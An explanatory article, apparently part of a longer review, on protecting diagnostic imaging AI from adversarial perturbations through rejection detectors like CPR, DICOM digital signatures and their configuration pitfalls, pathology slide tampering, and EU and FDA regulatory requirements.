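CPR (consistent prediction-based rejection) runs PGD on every incoming image and rejects the image if a tiny further change alters the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, the group allowed changes of up to 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels, which was enough to reject about 5% of the clean images that the model labelled correctly. CPR is a practical version of the detector in Tramèr's second theorem, except that PGD may miss a change that an exhaustive search would find. The ten PGD steps also make each diagnosis many times slower.

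Chen's group tested CPR against attacks designed for it, some to force rejections and others to produce a wrong answer stable enough to pass the check. This makes CPR's results more credible than those of Li's system, but none of the images were medical. On CIFAR-10, when the attack budget was twice that used in training, CPR still had the lowest loss of the methods tested, but that loss was 0.781.

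Chen's definition also allows a constant penalty for rejection, which would usually suit a clinic better. On digit images, an attacker could make the confidence-calibrated system fail outright on about 17% of images and reject the rest. The system's loss would then be about 0.25 with a constant penalty of 0.1, and about 0.58 with a penalty of 0.5.

Such a loss is harder to minimise than to measure, so developers have to train on a smoother substitute. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) studies which substitutes, when minimised, also minimise the original loss if both attacks and rejection are possible. It cites an earlier proof that, for linear models under attack, no convex loss (the easiest kind to minimise) is guaranteed to do this, even without rejection.

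### How a signature protects a scan

Software can verify the digital signatures that Levy and colleagues recommend without analysing the image. The process has five steps:

1. The scanner computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if any pixel does.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that no other device has. The result is the signature.
3. It stores the signature in the DICOM file with a certificate, which identifies the key's owner and contains a matching public key.
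4. Before the model reads the scan, the receiving software computes the hash again, decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two.
5. The software also checks that the certificate belongs to a scanner the hospital trusts. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the scan and sign it with their own key.

If somebody changes one pixel of a chest X-ray by one brightness level, the hashes no longer match. Neither hiding the features nor knowing the diagnostic model's parameters helps the attacker. An unusual but genuine scan passes, so patients with horseshoe kidneys or metal implants don't face the extra rejections that a detector might cause.

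When the check fails, the hospital can retrieve the original scan, verify its signature and run the model on that scan instead. The patient then gets the same automated diagnosis as if nobody had altered the scan. An attacker can still make the check fail by changing a single pixel, but if an intact copy exists, this causes only a delay.

Hospitals can't reconstruct the original scan from its signature, because a hash contains far too little information. If an intruder intercepts scans before they reach the PACS, as Mirsky's group did, only the scanner's workstation may still have the originals. Hospitals therefore need to keep originals there for a while or send a second copy by another route.

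*VeriOrigin* (2026) proposes embedding a watermark in the image that identifies where it came from, shows which parts someone changed and allows software to restore the original. The paper reports that the method remains fragile on MR images, so it can't yet replace a backup.

Hospitals and research archives more often use plain checksums, which are hashes without the encryption. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) reports that most institutions rely on off-the-shelf checksum tools to catch files damaged in storage. A checksum gives little protection against an intruder who can also change the list of checksums, because anyone can compute a new one for the altered file.

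### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A signature reveals only changes made to a scan after signing. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), the security part of the DICOM standard, describes a creator signature, which shows that the pixels have not changed since the device created the file. If an intruder controls that device, the device will sign altered scans.

NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026) also describes a signature for the technician or physician who approves a scan. This signature shows that the pixels are the ones that person saw. But a physician could approve and sign a scan without noticing that someone had already perturbed it. The creator signature is therefore more useful against these attacks.

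Signing doesn't stop a dishonest owner of the equipment either. Finlayson's dermatologist could perturb a photograph before the clinic's system signs it, and the insurer would receive the altered photograph with a valid signature. Fraud by the insurer is easier to catch. If an insurer perturbs a scan that a hospital has signed, an outside auditor can check the signature against the image the insurer gave its model.

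In pathology, Wang and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with glass slides or coverslips before they reach the laboratory. The scanner would record the tampering along with the tissue, and its signature on the image would still be valid because no one had altered the file.

They suggest a procedure for locating the problem after a detector flags a slide image:

1. Scan the same slide again locally. If the new image passes the detector, the problem is probably in the hospital's network or storage.
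2. If the detector flags the new image too, scan a reference slide known to be clean. If it also flags that image, the problem is probably in the scanner.
3. If the reference image passes, the patient's slide is the likely source.

A pathologist makes the diagnosis in the meantime. This procedure can make a false rejection look like physical tampering, because a rare tissue pattern could set off the detector on both scans of the patient's slide but not on the reference slide.

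The larger of Wang's two detectors caught 99.78% of perturbed images and rejected 0.48% of clean ones, but it had been trained to recognise the group's own universal attack. The images also appear to be small patches. At a rejection rate of 0.48% per patch, a clean slide with 1,000 patches would produce about five false alarms, so the laboratory would need a rule for how many flagged patches are too many.

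Detectors and robust classifiers can still help with tampering that happens before signing. But once signatures have stopped most attacks, an even smaller share of the scans that reach the detector are perturbed. In the earlier example, 10 of 100,000 scans were perturbed. If signatures stop nine of those, a detector with a false rejection rate of 0.1% will reject about 100 clean scans, with only one perturbed scan left to catch.

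### Why few hospitals can rely on signatures yet

DICOM has supported signatures since 2001, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, but the standard makes them optional. An older paper, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results*, attributes slow adoption to the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking certificates. Under the standard, each site is still responsible for arranging this itself.

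Manufacturers have been slow as well. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins says hospitals can't use most of DICOM's security features because manufacturers haven't implemented them. Innolitics' *DICOM Part 15 Security and Medical Device Software* reports that some major equipment still lacked them in 2022. Levy's group notes that some scanners can create signatures, but there seems to be no published count of hospitals that check them.

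The closest recent figure is for encryption in transit, which is a different protection. Trend Micro found that only about five of the 3,627 DICOM servers exposed to the internet (0.14%) used it. Servers that anyone can reach are probably worse protected than most, so this figure is a poor guide to the average hospital.

Hospitals that use signatures can still configure them badly. According to its manual, *dcmsign* (2022), OFFIS's widely available signing tool passes files that have no signature by default, so an attacker could delete the signature, alter the scan and have it accepted. The tool has a setting that rejects any file without a creator signature, and a hospital should turn it on once all its scanners sign their images.

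Systems between the scanner and the model can also invalidate the scanner's signature by changing the file's format. NEMA allows such a system to remove the invalid signatures and add its own. The check on the scan's origin then relies on the intermediate system instead of the scanner, and an intruder who controls that system could sign altered scans. A stricter profile in the standard requires systems to pass on the stored values bit for bit, which preserves the original signature.

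NEMA still permits MD5, an old hash function that its inventors advise against, so hospitals should require a newer one such as SHA-256. Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, which matters if a hospital wants to compare a new scan with an old one.

Buyers can find out in advance which signature profiles a product supports. DICOM's template for conformance statements, in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.2 2026c* (2026), has a section where manufacturers list these profiles or write "N/A". Desjardins advises hospitals to put such features in their purchase contracts, because manufacturers have little reason to add them unless buyers ask.

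### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. These measures could include both a detector and a robust classifier. The article sets no perturbation budget, detection rate or robust accuracy.

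Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess it. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, including medical devices.

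The US Food and Drug Administration's cybersecurity guidance for medical devices recommends that manufacturers analyse threats, protect data integrity and design devices to detect and recover from attacks. The agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists inputs crafted to fool a model among the threats to consider. Neither document is binding, and neither recommends detection over robustness or the reverse.

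Wang's group wants regulators to go further and require tests of adversarial robustness before a model enters clinical use. Such a rule would have to specify how to score a rejection, because under Li's measure a manufacturer could pass by rejecting perturbed scans that its model would have diagnosed correctly.
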